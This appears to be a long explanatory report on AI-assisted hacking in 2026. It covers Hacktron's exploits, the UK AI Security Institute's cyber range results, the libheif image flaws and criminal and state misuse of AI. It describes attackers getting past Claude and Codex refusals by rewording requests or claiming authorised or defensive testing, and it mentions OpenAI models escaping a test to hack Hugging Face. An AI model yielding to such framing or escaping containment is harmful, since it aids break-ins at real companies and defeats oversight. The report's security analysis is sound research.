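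In July, Pedhapati set a similar task for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Medium and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and for Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's xAI, this time with a recent version of Chrome as the target. Only Sol Ultra finished, at a cost of about $1,597. The AI cost was 30% lower than in April, even though the target was more up to date, and the task seems to have taken far fewer hours of human work.

Neither test gives a success rate, because that requires repeated attempts by the same model. Pedhapati had already done the whole job once before the July test, and presumably knew better what to ask for. The comparison of Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 during the OpenAI hack had the same weakness. Both comparisons favour the newer model, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but the same small company ran both.

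### Scores on known flaws

An attacker who has no flaw to start from must first find one. In July, Hacktron separately tested how well models do this, comparing frontier models with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, on 15 known flaws. Some models apparently did better than larger frontier ones on what Hacktron's *Security research & insights* calls "cost-to-recall", where recall is the share of the known flaws that a model finds. A cheap model can score better on such a measure even if it misses flaws that an expensive one finds. That suits a company that wants to scan a lot of code on a small budget, as well as an attacker, who may need only one flaw. But with 15 flaws, each one changes a model's recall by almost seven percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

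Exploit-writing benchmarks use larger scales, and OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 100% on one such benchmark, ExploitBench. An article on an Italian website, noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the same model scored 39.0% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. It scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, which noze calls the hardest of the three tests.

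The drop from 100% to 39% has at least two possible causes. The model's training data may have included the older flaws and published exploits for them, and recent flaws may be harder to exploit. The two scores aren't enough to tell these causes apart. The lower score is more relevant to what Hacktron needed in July, because the libheif flaw had entered the public catalogue only two months earlier.

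A benchmark counts every failure, but an attacker can drop a difficult flaw and try another, so a model that fails on six recent flaws out of ten may still be useful to them. This helps most when the attacker doesn't care which company they break into, because someone with a particular target, as Hacktron's team had, is limited to the flaws in that company's systems.

### The first simulated networks

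At OpenAI, the exploit got the researchers only as far as the forum server. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests whether models can carry out a whole attack. It builds simulated networks called cyber ranges, in which a model has to plan the attack, complete many steps in the right order and recover from its mistakes without human help.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small company network of about 20 machines in four sections. A successful attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, where AISI has planted a series of vulnerabilities that lead to control of it. No security team is watching, and the model is not penalized for setting off an alarm.

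Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to get to the end, in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls it a step up in a field that was already improving quickly. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the model took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, and performance was still rising at that point, so the success rate depends partly on the limit AISI chose.

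Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on shorter, separate tasks at expert level. It did much worse on the range because a single step it cannot get past ends the attack. The 32 steps are certainly not equally hard and independent, but if they were, a model would need to pass each one about 96% of the time to finish three attempts in ten. At 98% per step, it would finish about half. A small gain in reliability can look like a sudden leap when testers count only completed attacks.

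Within weeks, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to the institute's May results, which Shah (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. It was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs a plant, according to The Decoder. By then, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to finish one of the ranges, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

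Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from general release, so a criminal could not simply subscribe to it. Developers of open-weight models, however, can't monitor users or withdraw a model once people have copied it. AISI tested two open-weight models in mid-2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that they performed about as well as the best closed models had four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, open-weight models had been six to ten months behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got round this by asking again.

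GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI can't say whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. It also warns that the delay it measured doesn't predict when open-weight models will match the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

### Zero Energy

Unlike both earlier ranges, AISI's next range, Zero Energy, had no planted route, so a sceptic could no longer object that the models had solved puzzles designed to have a solution. Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months on it and worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber agency, reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test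 in five hours*. The designers followed many standard defensive practices.

AISI published the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on 1 December 2026. Three OpenAI models had tried the range. The times and costs below come from Constantin, and the number of runs comes from Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
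|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra had a twelfth run, which an unrelated technical fault cut short. The headlines about a break-in for $50 in 5 hours and 18 minutes refer to GPT-6.2 Astra's best run. Both Astra models cost roughly $10 or $11 per hour of work, so the newer one was cheaper almost entirely because it finished sooner.

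GPT-5.6 Sol failed even though a version of that model had written Pedhapati's Chrome exploit in July, so being able to write a difficult exploit was evidently not enough to take over a well-built network. AISI notes, though, that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more AI tokens or different instructions.

Besides trying known techniques, the two Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its ranges before. It is a considerable change from April, when Pedhapati had to spend 20 hours steering a model out of dead ends. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that it had expected the range to withstand attacks for a lot longer.

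Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse to help with hacking. Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no people watching for an intruder. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords or other credentials, but in effect they started as attackers who already had a foothold.

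Because of that head start, the test mainly measured what happens after the first break-in. At OpenAI, Claude helped with the first break-in, and people directed everything after it. Neither case shows a model doing both parts by itself against a well-defended company. AISI plans to test the two parts separately in the next version of Zero Energy, with one starting point outside the network and one inside.

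Other conditions made the test harder, or at least different. The models had no internet access, so they could not look anything up or download tools. Cutting them off was also a sensible precaution after OpenAI's models escaped from a test in July and hacked Hugging Face. The network was smaller than most companies' networks, so the models had less to search but also fewer mistakes to find. It also had no cloud services or real users, and Hacktron needed both to reach OpenAI's code. A model that can take over Zero Energy might not notice that a forum login also opens a ChatGPT account.

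Thesis9 also corrects some newspapers that compared the five months people spent building the range with the five hours a model needed to beat it. Building a network and breaking into it are different jobs, so the comparison doesn't show how long human attackers would have taken.

### What an attack costs

The institute's figures allow a rough estimate of what an attacker would have to spend. Suppose that each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and that the attacker keeps trying until one works. Let N be the expected number of attempts. The attacker makes one attempt and, with probability 1 − p, fails and needs N more on average. So N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p, and the expected spending is c/p.

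For GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, c is about $168. All 12 runs succeeded, so the estimated p is 1 and the expected cost is also about $168. The true p could be lower, because a model that succeeds 78% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. At that rate, the expected cost would be about $215.

As an illustration, suppose a real network is so much harder that only one attempt in ten succeeds. The expected cost of a success would then be $168 divided by 0.1, or $1,680, which is less than Pedhapati paid for AI tokens in April to attack one outdated browser. An unlucky attacker would pay more, since ten attempts in a row would all fail about 35% of the time.

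These estimates are probably a little low. The formula uses the mean cost of an attempt, but AISI's figure is a median, which a few unusually expensive runs would barely change. A failed attempt may also cost more than a successful one, because a model that never gets in keeps working until its budget runs out.

A cheaper model saves an attacker money only if it can complete the attack. AISI calculated that a full run on one of its ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But DeepSeek's model didn't get even as far as GLM-5.2 on The Last Ones, and if it has no chance of completing that attack, more runs won't help. On shorter tasks that DeepSeek's model and Opus 4.5 could both solve every time, DeepSeek's model cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

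The formula also assumes that earlier failures don't affect the chance of success on the next attempt, which may be wrong for a benchmark such as ExploitGym. A score of 42.4% could mean that the model has roughly a 42% chance of exploiting each flaw, in which case trying again helps. It could also mean that the model always exploits some flaws and never the others, in which case a second attempt wastes money.

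Even so, the estimate supports Fortune's warning to ordinary companies, such as the regional furniture maker. If a break-in requires only a few hundred or a few thousand dollars of computing and little human attention, a fairly small payoff can justify it. An attacker still has to turn the access into money, and the $168 does not include the cost of that work.

### Safeguards and defenders

AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra that ordinary customers can't buy, and OpenAI says it launched the model with tighter safeguards. OpenAI reports that in its own tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to talk it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got through, but an attack takes many requests, and each gives OpenAI another chance to notice the customer. People whom OpenAI has vetted can get a version that refuses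 less, similar to the edition of Claude Opus 4.8 that Hacktron's team had used.

Safeguards provide only temporary protection. If open-weight models continue to trail by four to seven months, one could match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027. AISI's caution about predicting the gap also applies to this estimate, which could be too early or too late.

The effect of human defenders is harder to estimate, and the cost formula no longer holds when they are present. Suppose the attacker with a one in ten chance per attempt faces a security team that is alerted by half of all failed attempts and then shuts the attacker out for good. The attacker's chance of ever getting in is p/(p + (1 − p)d), where p is the chance of success per attempt and d is the chance that a failure leads to being shut out. With p at 0.1 and d at 0.5, that is about 18%, however much the attacker is willing to spend.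 Without defenders, it would approach 100% with repeated attempts. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate an effect that tests without defenders leave out.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security firm Irregular, found that the model succeeded in all the exercises in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 94% and 85%, respectively. On evasion, or avoiding detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. Because the newer model was better at breaking in but not noticeably better at avoiding detection, a company that watches its network closely has more reason for confidence than the Zero Energy results alone would suggest.

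Irregular also reported that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets, while AISI said the same model took over a hardened network every time. The two organisations probably mean different things by "hardened", and the accidental head start in AISI's test may partly explain the difference. Irregular still concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

Tests of this kind cannot show whether anyone wants to attack a given company, since the models attacked Zero Energy on AISI's instructions. According to the research group Epoch AI, sceptics pointed out in the spring that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. This is a fair objection to the most alarming forecasts, but a company can suffer a serious break-in that falls short of a catastrophe and never makes the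 news.

The NCSC acted without waiting for such evidence, releasing Peter Haigh's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on the day AISI published its results. In the subtitle, the agency says that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". This is close to an official version of Fortune's warning, made ten weeks later with much better evidence about what the models can do. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency wants IT teams to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security fixes within hours.

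The agency had a reason to give such ordinary advice. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that a week earlier the agency had described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September and said that none of the weaknesses behind them were new. The models in Zero Energy had to discover a way in, whereas attackers outside the laboratory could still find companies that had not installed last year's fixes.

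## The same image flaw at other companies

OpenAI's forum was missing a year-old fix when Hacktron's researchers broke in. The researchers suspected that this was common, so after reporting the flaw to Discourse, they looked for other services that open iPhone photos with libheif. They named the campaign HEIF Heist and published it on 17 September, the day the press began reporting the OpenAI breach.

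Hacktron's *HEIF Heist* covers attacks on servers that decode HEIF, HEIC or AVIF images from strangers. AVIF is a newer web format that stores pictures in the same kind of file. The attacks use flaws in libheif and in libde265, a second library that helps decode iPhone photos. Hacktron credits the work to the three researchers from the OpenAI breach and a colleague, Sudhanshu Rajbhar, with help from its own software, Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

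### What happened at each company

Hacktron lists its findings under the words "A bug that could have allowed us to". The entry for OpenAI describes dumping the company's private repositories. The researchers never did this, although they did run commands on the forum's server. The list therefore mixes things they did with things they could have done, and each entry needs evidence from another source.

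| Company or product | What Hacktron reports | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's forum | Remote code execution | Code ran on the live server; Discourse confirmed the flaw |
| Slack | Remote code execution that exposes files | Code probably ran; Hacktron links to a video |
| Meta | Remote code execution in its core products through an image upload | Unclear whether code ran; the link leads to a libheif advisory, not to Meta |
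| A company that Hacktron doesn't name | Leak of users' tokens and of tokens for Amazon's cloud | A data leak, with no public evidence |
| GitHub Enterprise Server | Remote code execution by a logged-in user | GitHub lists a security fix |
| Next.js | Remote code execution without a login | Next.js published a fix |
| Ruby on Rails, Astro, Gatsby | The researchers traced libheif to them | Exposure inferred |
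| Shopify | It noticed the tests | No result known |

Every entry here involves more than a crash, though Trent also mentions image processors that crashed along the way. Rails, Astro and Gatsby, which are tools for building websites, come from a list by rootxharsh and colleagues. Hacktron also reports remote code execution on "multiple web frameworks" that it doesn't name, and these three may be among them. Trent names Shopify.

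The claims about Slack and Meta matter most for Fortune's warning because both companies run large security teams, but these claims are also the hardest to check. *Researchers use AI to find widespread software decoder flaw* (Johnson, 2026) states in its summary line that the bug "gave attackers" access to Meta's core products. That is stronger than Hacktron's own "could have", and nobody has reported that criminals used the flaw at Meta. Meta may well have been exposed, but neither Meta nor Slack has publicly described what the researchers reached.

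The GitHub entry in Hacktron's list of advisories is also odd, because it doesn't mention images. The flaw, CVE-2026-19118, is in GitHub Enterprise Server, the version of GitHub that companies run on their own machines. Hacktron describes it as a race between simultaneous uploads that a user who can already change a repository could exploit. The race may be a way of getting a picture to the decoder, or Hacktron may have included a separate discovery in the campaign. Either way, an outsider would first need somebody's account.

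Other organisations also install GitHub Enterprise Server, Discourse and Next.js. A flaw in one of these products can affect thousands of companies that Hacktron never targeted, but only if they run an affected version and, in some cases, use a particular setting.

### Cost and detection

Hacktron doesn't say how many companies it tested. Bradbury writes, without citing a source, that the bug affected "dozens of other major online services". That could equally mean services that use libheif or services that someone attacked.

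The whole campaign cost under $3,000 in AI tokens, according to Trent. In April, Pedhapati had spent $2,283 on one exploit for an outdated browser. The new figure excludes the researchers' time, which was probably the larger expense, since the work involved four specialists and took weeks.

Hacktron also says that the exploits have to be adapted to each server. An attacker has to work out which version of libheif the server runs and tailor the image to it, and some attempts succeeded only after thousands of uploads. With GPT-5.6 Sol, getting from a first look at a server to running code on it took roughly one to three days. At that pace, a small group could work through a list of companies.

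Trent reports Hacktron's claim that only Shopify noticed the thousands of failed uploads. That is alarming, because so many failures should be easy to notice, especially if some crash the program that opens the files. But Hacktron can know only about reactions that reached it. A company might have seen the crashes and fixed the cause without writing to anyone. The researchers presumably also tested products such as Next.js on their own machines, as they had first done with Discourse. No company could have noticed those tests, so the number that had a chance to notice may be small.

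Even so, a little detection would have helped a lot. Let p be the chance that an upload succeeds, and d the chance that a failed upload gets the attacker permanently shut out. The attacker's chance of ever getting in is again p/(p + (1 − p)d). Suppose one upload in a thousand works. The attacker's chance is then about 9% if the company catches one failure in a hundred, and about 91% if it catches one in ten thousand. These numbers are invented, and real attackers learn from their failures. But an attack that needs this many attempts gives the defender an unusually good opportunity to stop it, and most of Hacktron's targets missed that opportunity if its account is right.

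### How one library gets into so many products

Few companies choose libheif directly. A web developer who wants to make thumbnails picks an image tool such as ImageMagick, libvips or Sharp, which calls libheif to open iPhone photos. The image tool often comes with a Linux distribution, a ready-made server image or a web framework. When a company installs its forum software, libheif may be four or five layers down, and the company's staff may never have heard of it.

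Some projects also distribute their own copy of libheif. The programming language Julia offers it as a package, so its maintainers had to replace that copy separately. Julia's advisory *JLSEC-2026-1096* describes two bugs in versions of libheif before 1.22.0 that together could make a server return a converted picture with parts of the server's memory in the pixels. That memory can include secrets, or the addresses that the memory protection ASLR is meant to hide. The advisory lists WordPress, Sharp and ImageMagick among the exposed programs. HEIF Heist is named after leaks like these, because an attacker who can't run code on a server may still be able to steal data from its memory.

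Image decoders have caused similar trouble before. Hacktron compares its findings to ImageTragick, a set of ImageMagick flaws, and to two iPhone attacks that the spyware maker NSO Group carried out through image-processing code. Decoders are attractive targets because many programs open images automatically, before anyone has looked at them.

### Why the old fix had not reached the forum

A Linux distribution such as Debian usually freezes the version of each program when it publishes a stable release. Newer versions might break other software, so the distribution's maintainers keep the old one and copy individual security fixes into it, which they call backporting. Ubuntu's *USN-8683-1* (2026) shows how much work this takes. On 26 August, Ubuntu's maintainers fixed two libheif flaws in four old versions, including 1.1.0, when libheif's developers had already reached 1.23. One flaw affected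 only the three oldest versions and the other only the newest, so somebody had to check each flaw against each version. Three of the four fixes require Ubuntu Pro, a subscription that is free for up to five machines. A company without the subscription can install every ordinary update and still lack those three fixes.

This system depends on somebody recognising a change as a security fix. Nobody had labelled the 2025 change to libheif that way, so Debian's maintainers had no particular reason to pick it out from that year's other changes.

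Discourse tied the forum flaw to CVE-2026-32882, but the published description of that flaw doesn't match Hacktron's account. Intruder's *CVE-2026-32882* (2026) describes a fault that makes libheif read too far in memory, which can crash a program or leak data but doesn't let an attacker overwrite anything. Version 1.22.0 fixed the fault, and the entry dates from 19 May 2026. Hacktron's researchers describe a fault that lets an attacker write to memory, in code that changed a year earlier. Discourse may have used the closest existing number, or the exploit may have needed both faults, one to learn the memory addresses and one to take control. The second explanation would fit the researchers' remark that several fixes were missing from Debian's package, but it is a guess.

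If the May entry does belong to the forum flaw, the missing label explains only part of the delay. Cornelißen dates Debian's repaired package to 8 August, 81 days after the flaw received an official number. Following the NCSC's advice to install fixes within hours would not have protected the forum in July, because Debian had not yet released one. Discourse would have had to replace Debian's libheif with a newer version itself.

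Debian's repaired package doesn't by itself fix a Discourse forum, because Discourse comes as a ready-made server image with libheif inside. Organisations that run their own forum have to rebuild it. rootxharsh and colleagues warn that updating through the forum's web page may leave the old library in place. An administrator who saw that update succeed could reasonably but wrongly think the forum was fixed. Discourse itself repaired the forums it hosts for customers.

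Other libheif flaws took a similar course. CERT Coordination Center's *Libheif uncompressed codec lacks bounds check leading to application crash* (2026) describes one introduced in October 2024. A developer fixed it on 5 November 2025, version 1.21.0 included the fix at the end of the year, and the public notice came on 20 January 2026. For the 76 days between the fix and the notice, anyone who read libheif's code could see the repair, while most users had no warning. That flaw could apparently only crash a program, so little harm was likely. Fedora, another Linux distribution, took 33 days to close a report of a more serious flaw, which could let a crafted picture run code. According to Red Hat's *Bug 2506572* (2026), the report arrived on 23 July, the day Hacktron's team began to study Discourse's image uploads, and Fedora's maintainers closed it on 25 August.

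The number of repairs makes delays more likely. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026052069* (2026), a bulletin of 20 May, lists 22 libheif flaws. Version 1.22.1 then fixed another crash, according to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-49271*, and version 1.23.0 fixed a flaw that let a file use up a server's memory, according to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-50142*. An administrator who had updated to 1.22.0 in May soon needed to update again.

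### CVE-2026-84383 and the warning about Next.js

The administrator's new version also had a flaw that the forum's old one did not. Intruder's *CVE-2026-84383* (2026) describes an error in how libheif handles transparency that lets a crafted image write past the end of allocated memory. The flaw affects versions from 1.22.0 until the fix in 1.23.2. It is rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, assuming an attacker needs neither an account nor help from a user. Hacktron lists it among its discoveries.

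This is a different flaw from the one used to breach OpenAI's forum, which ran libheif 1.19.7, a version older than the affected range. Readers might confuse the two because the same researchers found both and the new flaw's entry appeared on 18 September, during the press coverage. To fix the forum's flaw, Debian's users needed an old repair that nobody had passed on to them. The new flaw affects recent versions of libheif, and its repair had only just come out. Fedora's package of 25 August, for example, was based on version 1.23.1, so it had the new flaw unless its maintainers had already added the repair.

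The team behind Next.js, a popular framework for building websites, had issued its own warning in August. The Hacker News' *Next.js Patches Critical AVIF and Windows Flaws Enabling Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) reports two critical flaws that each let a stranger run code on a server. One affects sites that convert pictures to AVIF, and Hacktron counts it as part of its campaign. The other affects sites that run on Windows, and nothing connects it to HEIF Heist. Neither flaw affected companies that ran Next.js on Linux with AVIF conversion off.

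### Chosen targets

Hacktron started from libheif and looked for well-known products that depend on it. That is a sensible way to find serious flaws, but it doesn't show what share of companies has them. Hacktron also lists its successes without saying how many attempts failed, so readers can't tell whether, for example, it succeeded in eight of ten attempts or eight of two hundred.

rootxharsh and colleagues do make a general claim, that any application is "highly likely" to be affected if it processes users' pictures and accepts these formats. The next sentence offers Hacktron's assistance. The claim is plausible for the summer of 2026, given how many repairs were in circulation, but it applies only to companies that decode such pictures on their own servers.

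Many companies don't run an image decoder that strangers can reach. A regional furniture maker, for example, may sell through a hosted shop and talk to customers by email. It is then exposed through its suppliers. If its staff use Slack, a flaw there could expose the firm's files even if the firm has been careful, and it could do little about this except choose its suppliers well. But a supplier such as Discourse can fix a flaw for all its hosted customers at once, which is faster than waiting for each of them to rebuild a server.

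Small firms that run their own websites are in a worse position. In October, researchers demonstrated an attack that uses a malicious HEIC upload against WordPress, the most widely used software for building websites. *WordPress HEIC Attack Can Trigger Remote Code Execution* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that the attack works only on servers with vulnerable image software. WordPress also normally lets only people with an account upload pictures. Still, a WordPress site is much more typical of what ordinary companies run than Meta's systems are.

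The delays support Fortune's warning better than the list of famous names does. Hacktron needed one to three days to turn a server's old libheif into a break-in, while the distributions took 33 and 81 days to deliver fixes for flaws that were already on record. An unlabelled fix used to be fairly likely to go unnoticed, since few people would read through a year of changes to an image library to find one, but Opus 4.8 found the gap in Debian's package in a single session. A company can remove this particular problem in an afternoon by disabling support for iPhone photos, but its servers probably run hundreds of other libraries that get their fixes through the same distributions.

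## Attacks by criminals and states that used AI

Hacktron's researchers stopped once they had proved their access, and then published their methods. Criminals and spies rarely do either, and most of what outsiders know about how they use AI comes from logs they left behind by mistake or from AI companies that caught them.

### An amateur with Claude Code

The most detailed logs came from a man who broke into at least 14 companies, though he seemed to know little about hacking. He worked from somebody else's hacked server. Its owner noticed, copied his working folder before cleaning the machine, and gave the copy to OALABS, a security research group. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, published in June 2026, draws on more than 1,000 sessions with coding agents. He used Claude Code for most of the work and Codex for a small part. The logs include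 his prompts, the tools the agents used and the models' reasoning, so OALABS could confirm that AI was involved.

His requests were often vague. flyingpenguin's *Mythos Buster*, a post on a security commentator's blog, quotes one that read "recon this", an instruction to look for ways in. From such prompts, Claude researched the services a company exposed to the internet, found vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, checked that they worked and collected data. It then wrote a report on each victim. One report, titled "Goldmine", ranked the companies by how much their data might be worth.

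The man mostly started the agents and persuaded them to continue when they refused. He told them that everything was part of an authorised security test. Across all those sessions, Claude Opus 4.5 raised nine policy violations and Codex raised one, and he got past them by asking again in milder words. Most of the refusals came when he asked how to make money from the data, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). He eventually got a list of suggestions that included extortion and selling access, but nothing in the logs shows that he earned anything. He also asked Claude to edit his résumé, which had his full name on it.

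Unlike Hacktron's breach, these logs reveal a lot about what amateurs can do with AI. They are also a useful check on the laboratory tests. Claude Opus 4.6 got only about halfway through AISI's small simulated network on average. The attacker used an older model and still got into 14 real companies, probably because he could abandon any company that proved difficult, and because a breach needn't involve taking over a whole network.

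Other logs suggest that his case was not unusual. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), Cisco's Talos security group studied prompt histories that hackers had accidentally exposed and found people of all skill levels using AI to develop attacks. Cisco Talos reports that some of them had it write very sophisticated malicious code. Oasis Security analysed the logs of a single attacker who used Claude against Mexican government bodies and collected about 150 gigabytes of sensitive data.

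### What Anthropic found among its own users

Anthropic can see how people use Claude, which gives it evidence that victims lack. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company noticed in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against roughly thirty targets, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in "a small number of cases," according to the report. The attackers persuaded Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a cybersecurity firm. Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

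There are good reasons to doubt that the percentage means much. An agent takes many small steps, so it can carry out nearly all the steps in an operation while people make the few decisions that matter, such as whom to attack. Skilled spies might also have managed a few successes in thirty attempts without AI, and nobody ran the same operation without it for comparison. Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic holds the logs and describes the targets only by type. The story makes Claude look powerful and Anthropic look vigilant, although few companies would invent a story in which a foreign intelligence service used their product.

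Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives much more detail and covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic says the way of working it saw in 2025 has since spread to every class of attacker it investigated.

| Attacker | What they did | What the AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state group | Targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Ran phishing campaigns, sorted stolen data and rebuilt malware that security products had detected |
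| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Stole data and demanded payment; one breach of a software supplier exposed about 200 of its customers | Nearly all the work in that breach |
| Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates | Targeted about 50 organisations | Searched for unknown flaws around the clock and found more than a dozen possible ones in a month |
| A lone French-speaking activist | Targeted European parties, media and think tanks; took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform | Helped write an exploit that worked on at least four websites |

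People stayed involved in these operations, mainly to set the targets and review what the AI had stolen. Not all of them were beginners; one of the two undergraduates had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking.

Anthropic thinks commentators worry too much about exploits, because AI also speeds up every other stage of an attack. The ShinyHunters cases support this. Most of those break-ins started with stolen credentials, which the attackers collected in bulk. One attacker downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. In another case, an attacker used one developer's stolen token to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. These attackers often faced no barrier like the memory protection that Hacktron's team needed Claude to get past.

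ShinyHunters was stealing data on a large scale before it used AI, so AI can't be the reason these crimes happen, but it may let a small group handle more victims at once. That matters to ordinary companies, since the victims included a French retail chain and a nonprofit organisation, and a regional furniture maker could easily be one of a software supplier's 200 customers.

The Russian case also weakens a reassuring laboratory finding, that newer models have not become much better at avoiding detection. The group's agents tested its malware against security products and, if it was detected, altered it until it no longer was. Companies that rely on recognising known malware will struggle against this. They have a better chance if they look for odd behaviour, such as an employee's account exporting whole mailboxes at night, because altering the malware doesn't change what the thief has to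 do.

None of the hacking cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic credits its safeguards for this, and it may be right. Without those models, the attackers in these reports used weaker tools than some models that other companies already sold by the autumn.

### The TanStack compromise

Intruders had already been in OpenAI's internal code repositories before Hacktron's team arrived, and there is no sign that those intruders used AI. On 11 May 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP put malicious code into TanStack, a collection of free components that programmers use to build websites. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* counts 84 malicious files in 42 packages. The group published them without stealing a password. Its code took over the machine that was preparing TanStack's releases, so the malicious packages went out through the project's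 normal channel, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm* explains.

Two OpenAI employees' devices downloaded malware in the supply chain attack on TanStack's npm packages. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the malware reached some of the internal repositories those employees could access and stole a limited amount of credential material. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had used the credentials, taken other code or accessed customers' data. But the repositories also held the certificates that OpenAI uses to prove its apps are genuine, so it had to replace them, and everyone with a ChatGPT app on a Mac had to update it.

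A setting that makes computers wait before installing brand-new packages would have stopped the download. OpenAI was already introducing it after an earlier incident, but had not yet applied it to those two devices. Such a delay helps protect companies from poisoned releases, but applying it to security fixes would go against the NCSC's advice to install them within hours and leave companies exposed for longer to flaws such as the one in libheif. Companies therefore have to treat security fixes differently from other updates.

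Unlike Hacktron's team, the TanStack thieves took credentials away. They didn't need a new AI model or an employee's Codex account.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. It was the largest theft of the year, and it is harder to classify than the other attacks. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group that had stolen $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025.

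Markovic (2026) uses Binance's own incident report to describe the attack in *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist*. The attack began in June, when an engineer looking for an AI coding tool installed a tampered program. Binance replaced his computer and reset his passwords, but the attackers had already learned what his job was and who his colleagues were. In September they approached another engineer with a fake job offer. After two interviews and a video call, they asked him to download some code as a test, and he downloaded it on a company computer. The code contained malware that Binance's security software did not recognise.

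On 20 October the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more engineers' machines. One belonged to the man they had targeted in June and held a token that allowed him to put software onto Binance's servers. Nine days later the attackers used his credentials to reach the service that approves transfers. Binance's partners froze about $3 billion of the money, and Binance promised to cover the losses.

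Commentators blamed AI for the Binance cryptocurrency theft before anyone had explained it. By 30 October, four days before Binance's account came out, an expert was warning of a coming "bloodbath of AI hacking" (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*, Fox Business). Roberts (2026), in Fortune's *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, accepted that there was no evidence of AI agents carrying out the attack, but thought its speed suggested that the hackers used AI to improve their methods.

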